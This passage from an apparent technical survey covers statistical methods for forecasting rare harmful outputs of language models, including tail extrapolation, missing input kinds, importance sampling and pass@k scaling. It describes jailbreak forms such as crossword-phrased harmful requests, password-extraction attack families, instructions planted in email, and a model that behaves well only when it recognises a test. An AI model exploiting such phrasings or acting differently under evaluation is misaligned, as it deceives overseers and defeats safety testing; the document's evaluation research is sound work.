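At R = 100, the tail line is too high on average but is still exceeded too often. Lowering the line to correct the average error makes the exceedance rate worse. This is compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that the forecast is too high in most trials, because a few evaluations that badly underestimate the slope cause most of the exceedances.

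At R = 1,000,000, the calibrated bound is nearly useless to a developer. In the earlier worked example, the true elicitation probability of the one-in-a-billion input is 45% if the tail stays straight, while the calibrated bound's average score corresponds to 99.5%. Ten scores are too few for a bound that is both reliable and informative at that distance.

### When a few inputs cause most of the harm

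Averages have a similar problem. Suppose one input in 10,000 causes a million dollars of damage and the rest cause none, so the average damage is $100 per input. An evaluation of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no harmful input, in which case its average is zero. Otherwise, its average is at least $1,000. The sample mean is right on average across evaluations, but nine developers in ten would get too low an estimate.

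Elicitation probabilities can behave the same way. If the line in the worked example describes every input, the failure rate q is about 1.3 in a million, and roughly 92% of it comes from inputs rarer than one in 1,000. The average elicitation probability in an evaluation of 1,000 inputs would be below q about four times in five.

For some kinds of harm, such as war casualties, the fitted tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. This happens when the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α) with α at or below 1. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) argues that the true mean must be finite, because harm has a maximum, H, such as the number of people alive for war deaths or everything a company has for its losses. But the observed losses are so far below H that the data look the same as if there were no maximum.

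Their method stretches the scale so that the maximum moves to infinity. With L as the smallest possible loss, each loss Y becomes

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation from Y to Z barely changes losses far below H. Taleb and Cirillo fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the upper tail of Z, convert it back to the original scale, and calculate the mean of Y above the threshold. They call this the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data. Unlike the sample mean, it includes the contribution of losses larger than any yet observed. The same approach works for other summary statistics, such as the standard deviation. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the shadow standard deviation of war casualties is about 2.8 times the sample value.

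However, a shadow mean can depend heavily on H. By Taleb and Cirillo's formula, if α = 0.5 and H is very large, raising H a hundredfold raises the shadow mean about tenfold. The data cannot determine H, since, as *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) acknowledges, no model can distinguish a very distant maximum from none at all. The shadow mean also depends on how the maximum enters the model. Cutting the distribution off sharply at H gives a higher mean than the smooth transformation, especially when α is below 1. Taleb and Cirillo object to the sharp cutoff because it makes risk measures unstable, but that does not show that their lower figure is more accurate.

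An elicitation probability cannot exceed 1, so its mean is always finite. The damage from a failure has no obvious limit, so a developer who wants to forecast total damage would have to choose a limit, H, and report how much the forecast depends on it.

### Choosing a bound for a release decision

How to judge a forecast depends on the decision it informs. If a developer will release a model only when inputs above some risk level are sufficiently rare, the forecast should be judged by its exceedance rate. If the developer is weighing total expected harm against benefits, the forecast should be right on average when measured in harm rather than in risk score. Zero average error in the risk score guarantees neither an acceptable exceedance rate nor an accurate average forecast of harm. It is more useful for comparing forecasting methods, or as a starting point for adding a deliberate margin.

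A developer can base the decision on an upper confidence bound, as Schwarzer and Niekum suggest, instead of adding a margin. These are the choices for the one-in-1,000 bound from ten exponential excesses.

| Bound | Multiple of the average excess | Average exceedance rate | Samples whose bound is high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 6.9 | 0.0052 | 46% |
| Calibrated | 10.0 | 0.0010 | 84% |
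| 95% upper confidence bound | 12.7 | 0.0003 | 95% |

A calibrated bound has the right exceedance rate over many evaluations, which suits a regulator overseeing many developers, or a company that releases many models and can tolerate an occasional breach. But 16% of samples still give a bound that is too low. An upper confidence bound is more suitable for a single release whose failure could be catastrophic, because it limits the chance that the bound from that one evaluation is too low. With 100 excesses, the three multiples are 6.9, 7.2 and 8.2, so the extra protection raises the bound by much less when the evaluation is larger.

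Selecting models by their forecasts weakens these guarantees. Suppose many models have the same true tail, and a developer releases only those whose unbiased bound is below the true one-in-1,000 level. The developer has underestimated the tail of every released model, and these models exceed their bounds at an average rate of about 0.0094, compared with 0.0052 for all the models. A developer who retrains a model until its forecast looks acceptable risks the same effect, and would need a fresh evaluation set for the final forecast.

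All these margins cover only uncertainty about the parameters of a known family of distributions. Gerrard and Tsanakas call their results a possible best case for this reason. If the tail bends upwards beyond the evaluation set, even the 95% upper confidence bound may be too low.

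## What happens when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of input

Every margin described so far assumes that the riskiest deployment inputs belong to the same tail as the evaluation inputs, which may not be true. Suppose a chat model almost always refuses harmful requests but complies half the time when the request is written as a crossword puzzle. If one prompt in 10,000 has this form, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten.

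Schwarzer and Niekum describe this situation as a mixture. A fraction ε of inputs belongs to a rare kind with its own distribution of risk scores, and the rest are common inputs. The chance that m independent evaluation inputs include no rare one is (1 − ε)^m, and the chance that n deployment inputs include at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the kind is absent from evaluation and present in deployment:

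(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε)).

For the crossword prompts, the chance is e^(−0.1) × (1 − e^(−10)), or about 90%. The table shows how the chance changes with ε when m = 1,000 and n = 100,000.

| Frequency of the kind | Expected number in evaluation | Expected number in deployment | Chance that only deployment contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | below 0.01% |
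| one in 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 37% |
| one in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 90% |
| one in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| one in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

A larger deployment widens the range of frequencies at which a kind of input is likely to be missing from the evaluation but appear in deployment. With the same evaluation and a billion deployment inputs, the chance of this is at least 90% for every kind with a frequency between one in 9,500 and one in 430 million. One risky kind in that range is enough for the forecast to fail.

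### Why this error can only lower the forecast

When the evaluation contains no rare inputs, the forecaster fits the line to common inputs alone. The highest score in deployment is the larger of the highest common score and the highest rare score. If the rare kind is risky enough to produce the highest score, the outcome rises but the forecast doesn't change. The missing-kind error is the size of that rise, and is zero if the rare kind is safe. This error can never make a forecast too high, but the forecast can still be too high if a large rank or curvature error outweighs it.

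The error from missing a rare kind of input can be large. Suppose the common inputs follow the line in the earlier worked example, which gives the one-in-100,000 input an elicitation probability of 1.7%. The crossword prompts, with an elicitation probability of 50%, then score about 9.5 slope units above the highest score expected among common inputs in deployment. The average rank error at this ratio of deployment to evaluation size is only 1.5 units, in the opposite direction.

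The other two forecasts are also wrong. In 100,000 tries, the common inputs would cause about 0.13 failures, and the ten crossword prompts would add about five. The line also gives a frequency of one in 2.4 billion for inputs with an elicitation probability of at least 50%, but the true frequency is one in 10,000.

Roughly one evaluation in ten does include a crossword prompt, and the forecast is then too high. If the nine other scores lie exactly on their line, a single crossword prompt at the top tilts the fit enough to raise the forecast from 1.7% to 99.9%. Schwarzer and Niekum warn of this instability whenever an evaluation is expected to contain about one rare input. The line becomes reliable again only when the evaluation contains many more rare inputs than fitted scores, because the fitted scores then usually all come from rare inputs.

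A better forecasting method does not solve the problem. Suppose two models behave identically on common inputs, but the second also refuses crossword prompts. Nine in ten evaluations contain no crossword prompts, so both models get the same scores on them. Any method that forecasts from those scores must give both models the same forecast, even though the true risk is 2% for the first and at least 50% for the second. Fitting more scores, changing the plotting positions or using a generalised Pareto distribution makes no difference. A forecaster could avoid under-prediction by always forecasting 100%, but a developer would learn nothing from that forecast.

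A record of earlier forecasts and outcomes helps a little, because it shows how far forecasts usually fall short. Schwarzer and Niekum learned corrections from 33 sets of toxic prompts and applied them to seven others. Adding a constant to the forecast reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0, and rescaling the forecast as well reduced the error by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3. Such corrections can remove an average shortfall, but they can't identify which evaluations lack a dangerous kind of input.

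### Eleven models and real toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum built their main experiments around rare kinds of input, so those experiments cannot show how often the problem arises naturally. Their test on eleven open models gives better evidence of this, and its forecasts were too low for every model. The test used 85,601 different English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The risk score was based on the probability that the model's reply would begin with a word or word fragment from a list of offensive ones.

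For each model, they drew 44 evaluation prompts and a larger deployment set, made a forecast, and compared it with the highest probability in deployment. They repeated this 200 times at each of several deployment sizes. The table gives the median factor by which the highest probability exceeded the forecast, at the worst deployment size for each model. The number in a model's name is its size in parameters (M for million, B for billion).

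| Qwen3 model | Factor | Gemma 3 model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

The factors show no consistent trend with model size. The two largest Gemma models have the largest factors, but the largest Qwen model does better than every other Qwen model except the smallest. Each factor comes from the model's worst deployment size, so the factors are larger than they would be at a typical deployment size and can't be used to rank the models.

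Nobody has measured how much of the total forecast error comes from curvature in the tail and how much from missing kinds of input. With 44 prompts, the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the evaluation set, so ordinary curvature could account for much of the shortfall. The rank error cannot explain the shortfall, because it raises the forecast on average when the line uses ten scores. Either curvature or missing kinds of input could explain why the smallest Qwen model's forecasts change from too low to too high in the larger WildChat evaluations.

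The score is also a narrow measure of harm. A reply can begin with an offensive word because it quotes the user, and a reply that begins politely can go on to explain how to make a weapon. The test shows that the forecast can fail badly on prompts that nobody designed to break it, but it gives little evidence of how badly the forecast would fail for more serious harms.

### When deployment differs from the evaluation

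So far, evaluation and deployment inputs have come from the same population, and the evaluation has missed the rare kind by bad luck. The kind can also be more common in deployment than in the population from which the evaluation came. If its frequencies there are ε_d and ε_e, the chance that only deployment contains it becomes

(1 − ε_e)^m × [1 − (1 − ε_d)^n].

Schwarzer and Niekum regard sampling luck and a changed population as two ends of one continuum. One practical difference is that enlarging the evaluation helps only if ε_e is above zero. When ε_e is zero, even a million tests will include no inputs of the rare kind.

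Unlike a missing kind of input, a difference between the evaluation and deployment populations can make a forecast too high as well as too low. For example, professional red-teamers probably write riskier prompts than ordinary users do, so a forecast based on their prompts may exaggerate the risk in ordinary use.

In the experiment where a language model has to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a shift between evaluation and deployment. They took all the evaluation prompts from the mildest family of attacks and all the deployment prompts from four other families. The forecast's mean squared error, in powers of ten, rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so a typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000.

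Much smaller changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguards, and estimated how likely several open models were to answer each version harmfully. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest of the 25 versions raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, from one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest versions produced harmful answers. The lowest estimates are much harder to check, and if they are too low, the true increases are smaller.

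This matters when the users change, because new users phrase things differently, and it matters more when users adapt. Someone who keeps rephrasing a request until it works will find the riskiest version rather than a typical one. People also share what works. A kind of prompt that occurs once in a million has a 9.5% chance of appearing in the deployment of 100,000 but not in the evaluation. If it becomes a hundred times more common after release, that chance rises to 99.9%.

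Angell and colleagues also found that their estimates could forecast the worst case on unseen prompts. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Each request had a 99.99% chance of having at least one of its 25 versions in the evaluation, so a kind of request was very unlikely to be missing.

New tools create inputs for which ε_e is exactly zero. For example, when a developer connects a chat model to email, the model starts to process text from strangers, some of whom may write instructions aimed at it. An evaluation of the model without email contains none of these inputs. Replaying real conversations before release keeps the mix of prompts close to current traffic, but it cannot supply inputs from a tool that no user has had yet.

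The most extreme case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Every deployment input is then of a kind missing from the evaluation, even if its wording matches a test input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing such a model on a population of inputs so broad that any deployment input has at least a tiny chance of appearing. A developer would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that population. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. The proposal is untested, and it depends on being able to estimate extremely small probabilities.

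### Populations that look alike and differ in the tail

A developer cannot rule out a dangerous shift by checking that evaluation and deployment scores have similar distributions under the usual measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because both are averages, a large change to very few inputs barely affects them.

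Schwarzer and Niekum prove this with an example. Give the evaluation scores an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the one-in-n score is log n. In deployment, raise the scores of a fraction 2/n of the inputs by log n + D, where D can be as large as you like. At least two inputs in n now score above log n + D, so the one-in-n score has risen by at least D. Yet the KL divergence is at most

(3/n) × log(1 + 2e^D),

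and the Wasserstein distance is at most 2(log n + D)/n. For n = 100,000 and D = 10, these limits are about 0.0003 and 0.0004. In the worked example, a rise of ten slope units would turn an elicitation probability of 1.7% into one of 49%. Scoring 1,000 inputs from the new population would not reveal the change either, because 98% of such samples would contain none of the altered inputs.

A developer can allow for the shift if the ratio of the tail probabilities is bounded. Let S_e(s) and S_d(s) be the probabilities that an input scores above s in evaluation and in deployment, and suppose that S_d(s) is at most ρ × S_e(s) for every high score s. At the one-in-n deployment score, S_d equals 1/n, so S_e is at least 1/(ρn). That score is no higher than the one-in-ρn score of the evaluation population, so the developer can forecast for ρn inputs instead of n.

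If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation population, and the model treats it the same way in both, ρ is at most 10. In the worked example, the developer would then use the forecast for a million inputs, 6.5%, instead of 1.7%. This accounts only for the shift. The line still has its rank and curvature errors, and it is now extrapolated further. Justifying a value of ρ is harder. If deployment adds a new tool, or the model recognises tests, there may be no finite value that is large enough.

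### What kinds seen only once can reveal

Good–Turing estimation estimates the share of future inputs that will belong to kinds missing from a sample. A developer sorts the m evaluation inputs into kinds, counts the kinds that appear exactly once (N₁), and divides that count by m to get the estimate, N₁/m.

It works because a kind that appears once was nearly missed. If kind j has frequency ε_j, the expected value of N₁/m is

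Σ ε_j × (1 − ε_j)^(m−1), summed over all kinds.

Each term is the frequency of one kind of input multiplied by the chance that a sample of m − 1 inputs misses it, so the sum is the expected share of traffic that belongs to kinds missing from such a sample. When m is large, the expected share is almost the same for a sample of m inputs.

Suppose 40 kinds of prompt each appear exactly once in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts. About 4% of future prompts will then be of kinds that the evaluation lacks, or roughly 4,000 prompts in a deployment of 100,000. The method also works for kinds of failure. If 10,000 tests produce 12 failures, and seven of these are the only example of their kind, new kinds of failure should occur about seven times in every 10,000 inputs. More than half of future failures would then be of kinds that the tests missed.

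A low estimate is much less informative. Suppose the crossword prompts are the only rare kind. In about 90% of evaluations of 1,000 prompts, no crossword prompt appears, and the estimate is zero. In about 9%, exactly one appears, and the estimate is one in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The estimate is correct when averaged over many evaluations, but it is almost never correct in a single one.

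The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts the inputs. The estimate is close to 100% if every differently worded prompt counts as its own kind, and zero if all prompts count as one kind. A high estimate does not mean that the unseen kinds are dangerous. The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same population, so it does not account for new tools or new groups of users.

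Forecasting the number of new kinds in a much larger deployment is harder still. Adding up e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε)) over all kinds gives the expected number that only deployment contains. Good and Toulmin showed how to estimate this sum from the evaluation as

R × N₁ − R² × N₂ + R³ × N₃ − …,

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. This works when deployment is no larger than the evaluation. At R = 100, a single extra kind seen twice lowers the answer by 10,000.

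### Searching for failures and reweighting them

The main alternative to waiting for a rare input is importance sampling, in which the tester searches for inputs that cause failures and then corrects for having searched. If input x has probability f(x) in deployment and the tester draws it with probability g(x), each failure on it counts with weight f(x)/g(x). A failing input drawn a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much, so the weighted average still estimates the true failure rate.

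Wu and Hilton tested this on small language models with one to four layers. The inputs were random text from eight artificial populations, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish words. The event they studied was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and population, they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

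Researchers compared two importance sampling methods with two activation extrapolation methods, which model the numbers inside the network and never look for a failing input. The better extrapolation method records these numbers just before the model's output for many random inputs, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. From 65,000 inputs, it can form about four billion combinations.

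Both importance sampling methods had lower errors than activation extrapolation, and all the methods beat ordinary sampling. But many of the estimates were exactly zero, which makes the error measure infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those true probabilities.

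Parulekar and Liu devised an error measure that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise under-estimates. On the same test, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to over-estimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats the two parts of each record as independent when they are not.

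They also introduced a method that works in stages, like that of Eshra and colleagues, but moves the network's internal numbers towards the target instead of generating new prompts. When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, the new method beat all the earlier ones on two of the three models and tied with activation extrapolation on the third. When underestimates are much worse, activation extrapolation did better because it mostly overestimated, so it may be the better choice for a developer worried about catastrophic failures, even though it is less accurate.

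### Why a missed failure mode lowers the estimate

Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate as long as the search could, in principle, reach every failure, but the estimate can still be too low nearly every time. Suppose two kinds of input always cause failures. Kind A makes up two inputs per million and kind B eight, so the true failure rate is ten per million. The tester knows only about A, and draws half of the test inputs from A and half from ordinary traffic.

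1. In 1,000 tests, about 500 inputs are of kind A. Each has a weight of about 0.000004, so together they contribute two per million to the estimate.
2. An input of kind B can appear only in the ordinary half. The chance that any does is about 0.4%.
3. In the other 99.6% of cases, the estimate is about two per million, five times too low. Its calculated standard error is only about 3%, because the 500 failures of kind A agree so well.
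4. If an input of kind B does appear, its weight is 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2,000 per million.

The rare jumps make the estimate right on average, but a tester who runs the search once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, with a reassuringly small error bar. Repeating the search a few times would probably give the same result.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn about this problem in safety tests of self-driving cars. Efficient importance sampling has to target the most probable point in each separate region of failures, and a method that misses one can badly underestimate the risk while passing the standard checks. They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, by training a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures. The boundary is guaranteed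 to enclose every failure only if making a condition more extreme never turns a failure into a success, and prompts can't be ordered in this way.

Some failures may be impossible to find by searching. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes are effectively random. For this reason, ARC remains more interested in activation extrapolation despite its weaker results. But activation extrapolation also learns from a sample of inputs, so it will probably miss a rare kind of input that produces internal numbers unlike any combination of those in the sample.

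Importance sampling of inputs is also limited outside the laboratory because the weights are unknown. Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability of every input because they had designed the populations, but no developer has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. A rougher version works for kinds of input that the developer has already identified. If one in 10,000 logged prompts is a crossword, the developer can write 100 crossword prompts and measure their average elicitation probability. An average of 50% would add 0.5/10,000 to the estimated failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one crossword.

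### Rare outputs from known prompts

Two recent methods avoid unknown weights by searching over a model's outputs instead of its inputs. A tester with access to the model can calculate the probability of any output for a given prompt, and therefore that output's exact weight.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model they sample from by weakening the internal signal associated with refusing. They blend this model with the original, or let it write only the start of a reply, so that its outputs don't differ too much from the original's. They then choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates. On harmful requests and on tests for flattery and made-up facts, their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. Blending keeps all of the original's outputs possible, but the example with kinds A and B shows that this may not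 be enough. If the original can fail in a way that doesn't involve the refusal signal, the unsafe version may rarely fail that way, and the estimate will usually be too low.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled reply), Pernice and Aranguri use an unsafe version of Qwen 3 4B to estimate how often the original model complies with a harmful request. They create a series of intermediate models by averaging the two models' scores for each possible next token, with varying weights, and measure how often each one complies. Once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture approaches the original model, so they extend the line to the original.

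The method was tested on prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 tries. It had to distinguish prompts that would produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000 tries from prompts that would produce none. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. However, this test measures how well the method ranks prompts, and a method can rank prompts correctly even if every rate it estimates is wrong by a factor of ten.

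The straight line is again an empirical pattern that may not hold for other models or behaviours. The fit may also be biased slightly upward, because it uses only mixtures for which the model complied at least once. If the true rate were 0.5% and each mixture had 100 replies, the measured rates included in the fit would average 1.3%.

Both methods improve a developer's estimates of elicitation probabilities for the prompts in the evaluation set, but neither adds a kind of prompt that the set lacks. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their method to a whole red-teaming system. A developer would measure how often the system finds any harmful reply from each mixture, then extrapolate that rate to the original model. The extrapolation would cover every kind of prompt that the red-teaming system can write, but no others.

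## Errors from repeated attempts and from noisy measurement

People often send a model the same request more than once, and an attacker may send it thousands of times. A developer who has tried each evaluation input only a few times must forecast the effect of many tries. This differs from the tail-line forecast, which extends to more inputs rather than more tries at the same inputs. Both forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which are hard to estimate from sampled outputs and an imperfect grader.

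### Why misses fall as a power of the number of tries

For a single input with elicitation probability p, the chance that t independent tries all miss the behaviour is (1 − p)^t, which falls exponentially with t. With p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. The average of this chance over a set of inputs often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of t. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in the same data, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests.

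This happens because some inputs have a very small elicitation probability p. Let f(p) be the density of p across inputs, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C × p^(b−1), where b is positive. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has a short derivation.

1. The average miss rate is E[(1 − p)^t] = ∫ (1 − p)^t f(p) dp.
2. When t is large, only inputs with a small p still contribute. For these, (1 − p)^t is close to e^(−tp), and f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1).
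3. Substituting z = tp turns the integral into C × t^(−b) × ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz.
4. The remaining integral is a constant, Γ(b), so the average miss rate is about C × Γ(b) × t^(−b).

After t tries, inputs with p far above 1/t have almost certainly produced the behaviour, and inputs with p far below 1/t probably haven't. The miss rate therefore depends mainly on the share of inputs with p below about 1/t. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the miss rate is exactly 1/(t + 1). If b = 0.5, inputs with a tiny p are more common, and making a hundred times as many tries cuts the miss rate only to a tenth. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the miss rate follows a power law in t only if the density has this form near zero.

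### When the power law fails

The power law over-predicts risk if the model never produces the behaviour for some inputs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) considers a set in which half the inputs have a 30% chance of producing the behaviour on each try and the other half have no chance. The average probability of not seeing the behaviour is 85% after one try and 58% after five. A power law through those two points gives 17% after 1,000 tries, so it forecasts the behaviour on 83% of inputs, when the true figure is 50%.

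A power-law forecast under-predicts failures if no input has p below some minimum, because the miss rate then eventually falls exponentially. For example, if b = 0.5 but no p is below 0.001, a power law through the miss rates for 10 and 100 tries implies that about 0.35% of inputs will produce no failure in 10,000 tries. The true share is below one in ten million. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this kind of departure in Llama 3 8B, whose miss rate fell faster than any power law. The model complied with every harmful request within the sampling budget. Any finite set of inputs has a lowest non-zero p, so the power law must eventually stop holding as the number of tries grows.

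A developer can also under-predict failures by recording a probability of zero for every input that never produced the behaviour. If every input has a 0.1% chance of failing per try and gets 100 tries, about 90% of the inputs will show no failures. The developer would conclude that only the other 10% can fail, but nearly all the inputs would fail at least once within 10,000 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid this error by treating the probability for such inputs as lying between 0 and 1/n, where n is the number of tries.

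All these calculations assume that each try is independent and has the same probability p. An attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal may succeed sooner, which would make the forecast too low.

### Fitting a distribution to the counts

Researchers call the average chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. They first used it for tasks such as programming, where success is good, but the same calculation applies to harmful behaviour. They usually extrapolate it by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, which assumes a power law. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points used to fit the line all come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and that the power law may not yet hold after only a few tries. On real data, the line sometimes forecast success rates above 100%.

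Schaeffer and colleagues had instead grouped the measured success rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the bins. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the line fit. But Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that the fitted distribution puts too much weight near p = 0, so its forecasts for many tries are too low.

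Their replacement, the beta-binomial fit, skips the bins. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given p, the number of successes on an input follows a binomial distribution. The fit chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and the forecast miss rate for t tries is then

B(α, β + t)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For large t this falls as t^(−α), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives. Kazdan and colleagues also spend more of the budget on hard inputs, by always giving the next try to one of the inputs with the fewest successes so far.

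In one synthetic test, they drew 64 values of p evenly between 0 and 1, allowed 256 tries in total, and forecast the success rate for 1,000 tries per input. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Method | Equal tries per input | More tries for hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The test favours the beta-binomial fit, since an even spread is a beta distribution. On real records of 10,000 tries per input, the method was still the most accurate overall, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. However, 10,000 tries are too few to measure values of p much below one in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues note that large developers need forecasts for far more than 10,000 tries.

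### More inputs cannot replace more tries

Even an unlimited number of inputs may not be enough to forecast failures over repeated attempts if each input gets only a few tries. Suppose a developer tries every input once and sees the behaviour 0.5% of the time. The developer can't tell from these results whether every input has a 0.5% chance of producing the behaviour on each try, or whether one input in 200 always produces it and the rest never do. If every input has a 0.5% chance, 1,000 tries per input would produce the behaviour at least once on 99.3% of inputs. If only one in 200 ever produces it, the share stays at 0.5% however many times each input is tried.

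Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With 16 tries per input, the counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^16, but the miss rate after 1,000 tries depends on averages up to p^1000. So, apart from special cases, many different forecasts fit the same counts. To measure how much these forecasts can differ, Singh and Singh took public records of 10,000 tries per problem and calculated the full range of miss rates consistent with shorter evaluations, assuming unlimited problems of the same kind.

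| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 tries | Range allowed by 16 tries each | Range allowed by 64 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

Sixty-four tries make the ranges much narrower here only because these sets happen to have favourable distributions of p. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range for 64 tries is still 22% wide. The uncertainty would also be larger with about 100 real problems than with unlimited ones.

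The beta-binomial fit can fall well outside these ranges. Even with 64 tries per problem, it overestimated the unsolved share of MATH problems by a third for Llama 3 8B and by over 40% for the 70B model. On GSM8K, it underestimated the unsolved share by a factor of at least 85. One GSM8K problem had p = 0.13% and every other problem had p above 20%, a pattern that no smooth beta curve fits well. If solving these problems were the harmful behaviour, the fit would under-predict harm on MATH and over-predict it on GSM8K.

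How accurate the forecast looks also depends on how zero counts are treated. The model never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries. In the table, these problems count as impossible, which makes the beta-binomial forecast of 72% look nearly perfect. When Singh and Singh instead added half a success to every count, a standard adjustment, the unsolved share dropped to 68%, and the same forecast looked too high.

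### Noise that looks like a tail

Sampling error can also make the tail-line forecast too high. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have p = 1%, and a developer estimates each p from 100 outputs. By chance, a few inputs produce the behaviour four, five or six times. The highest estimate is 5% or 6% in about nine evaluations out of ten, and the tenth-highest is almost always 4%. A line through these two estimates gives between 9% and 15% for the one-in-a-million input. The true value is 1%, because every input has the same p and the estimates differ only through sampling error.

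When inputs do differ, the highest estimates come partly from risky inputs and partly from unlucky samples, so noise still tends to raise the forecast. Noise also makes it harder to tell which inputs are risky. In their grid experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum correctly identified about 16% of the riskiest tasks from one sampled episode per task, and 68% from 32 episodes per task.

Jones and colleagues faced this problem in their test with sampled outputs. They sampled 100 outputs per prompt, then raised that to 500 if fewer than ten prompts for a substance had produced the key word. They also estimated the deployment probabilities by sampling, so noise could raise both the forecasts and the outcomes. The test therefore can't show how far noise pushes a forecast above the true probabilities.

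One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all inputs. The pull is strongest when sampling noise could explain most of the differences between estimates. In the example with identical inputs, noise explains all of them, so every estimate moves to about 1%. If p instead follows a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 99, which also has a mean of 1%, the shrunk estimate is

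(successes + 1)/(tries + 100).

Shrinkage lowers the estimate for an input with six successes in 100 tries from 6% to 3.5%. This is the best guess for that input, but a line fitted to shrunk estimates would understate the tail, whereas one fitted to raw estimates would overstate it. In this distribution, one input in 1,000 has a true success probability p of at least 6.7%. The corresponding cutoff is 9% to 10% for raw estimates and only 5% to 5.5% for shrunk ones. A forecaster should take the tail from the fitted distribution of p, although the answer then depends on the beta distribution being right far into the tail.

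Another remedy is to sample the top inputs again and discard their first estimates. In the example with identical inputs, generating 10,000 fresh outputs for each of the top ten would take as much computation as the original evaluation and reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points. The new estimates are unbiased for those ten inputs, but the first round may have missed some of the riskiest inputs, which would make the estimated tail too low. A developer can reduce this risk by resampling the top hundred, and can limit the extra sampling by stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the highest, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

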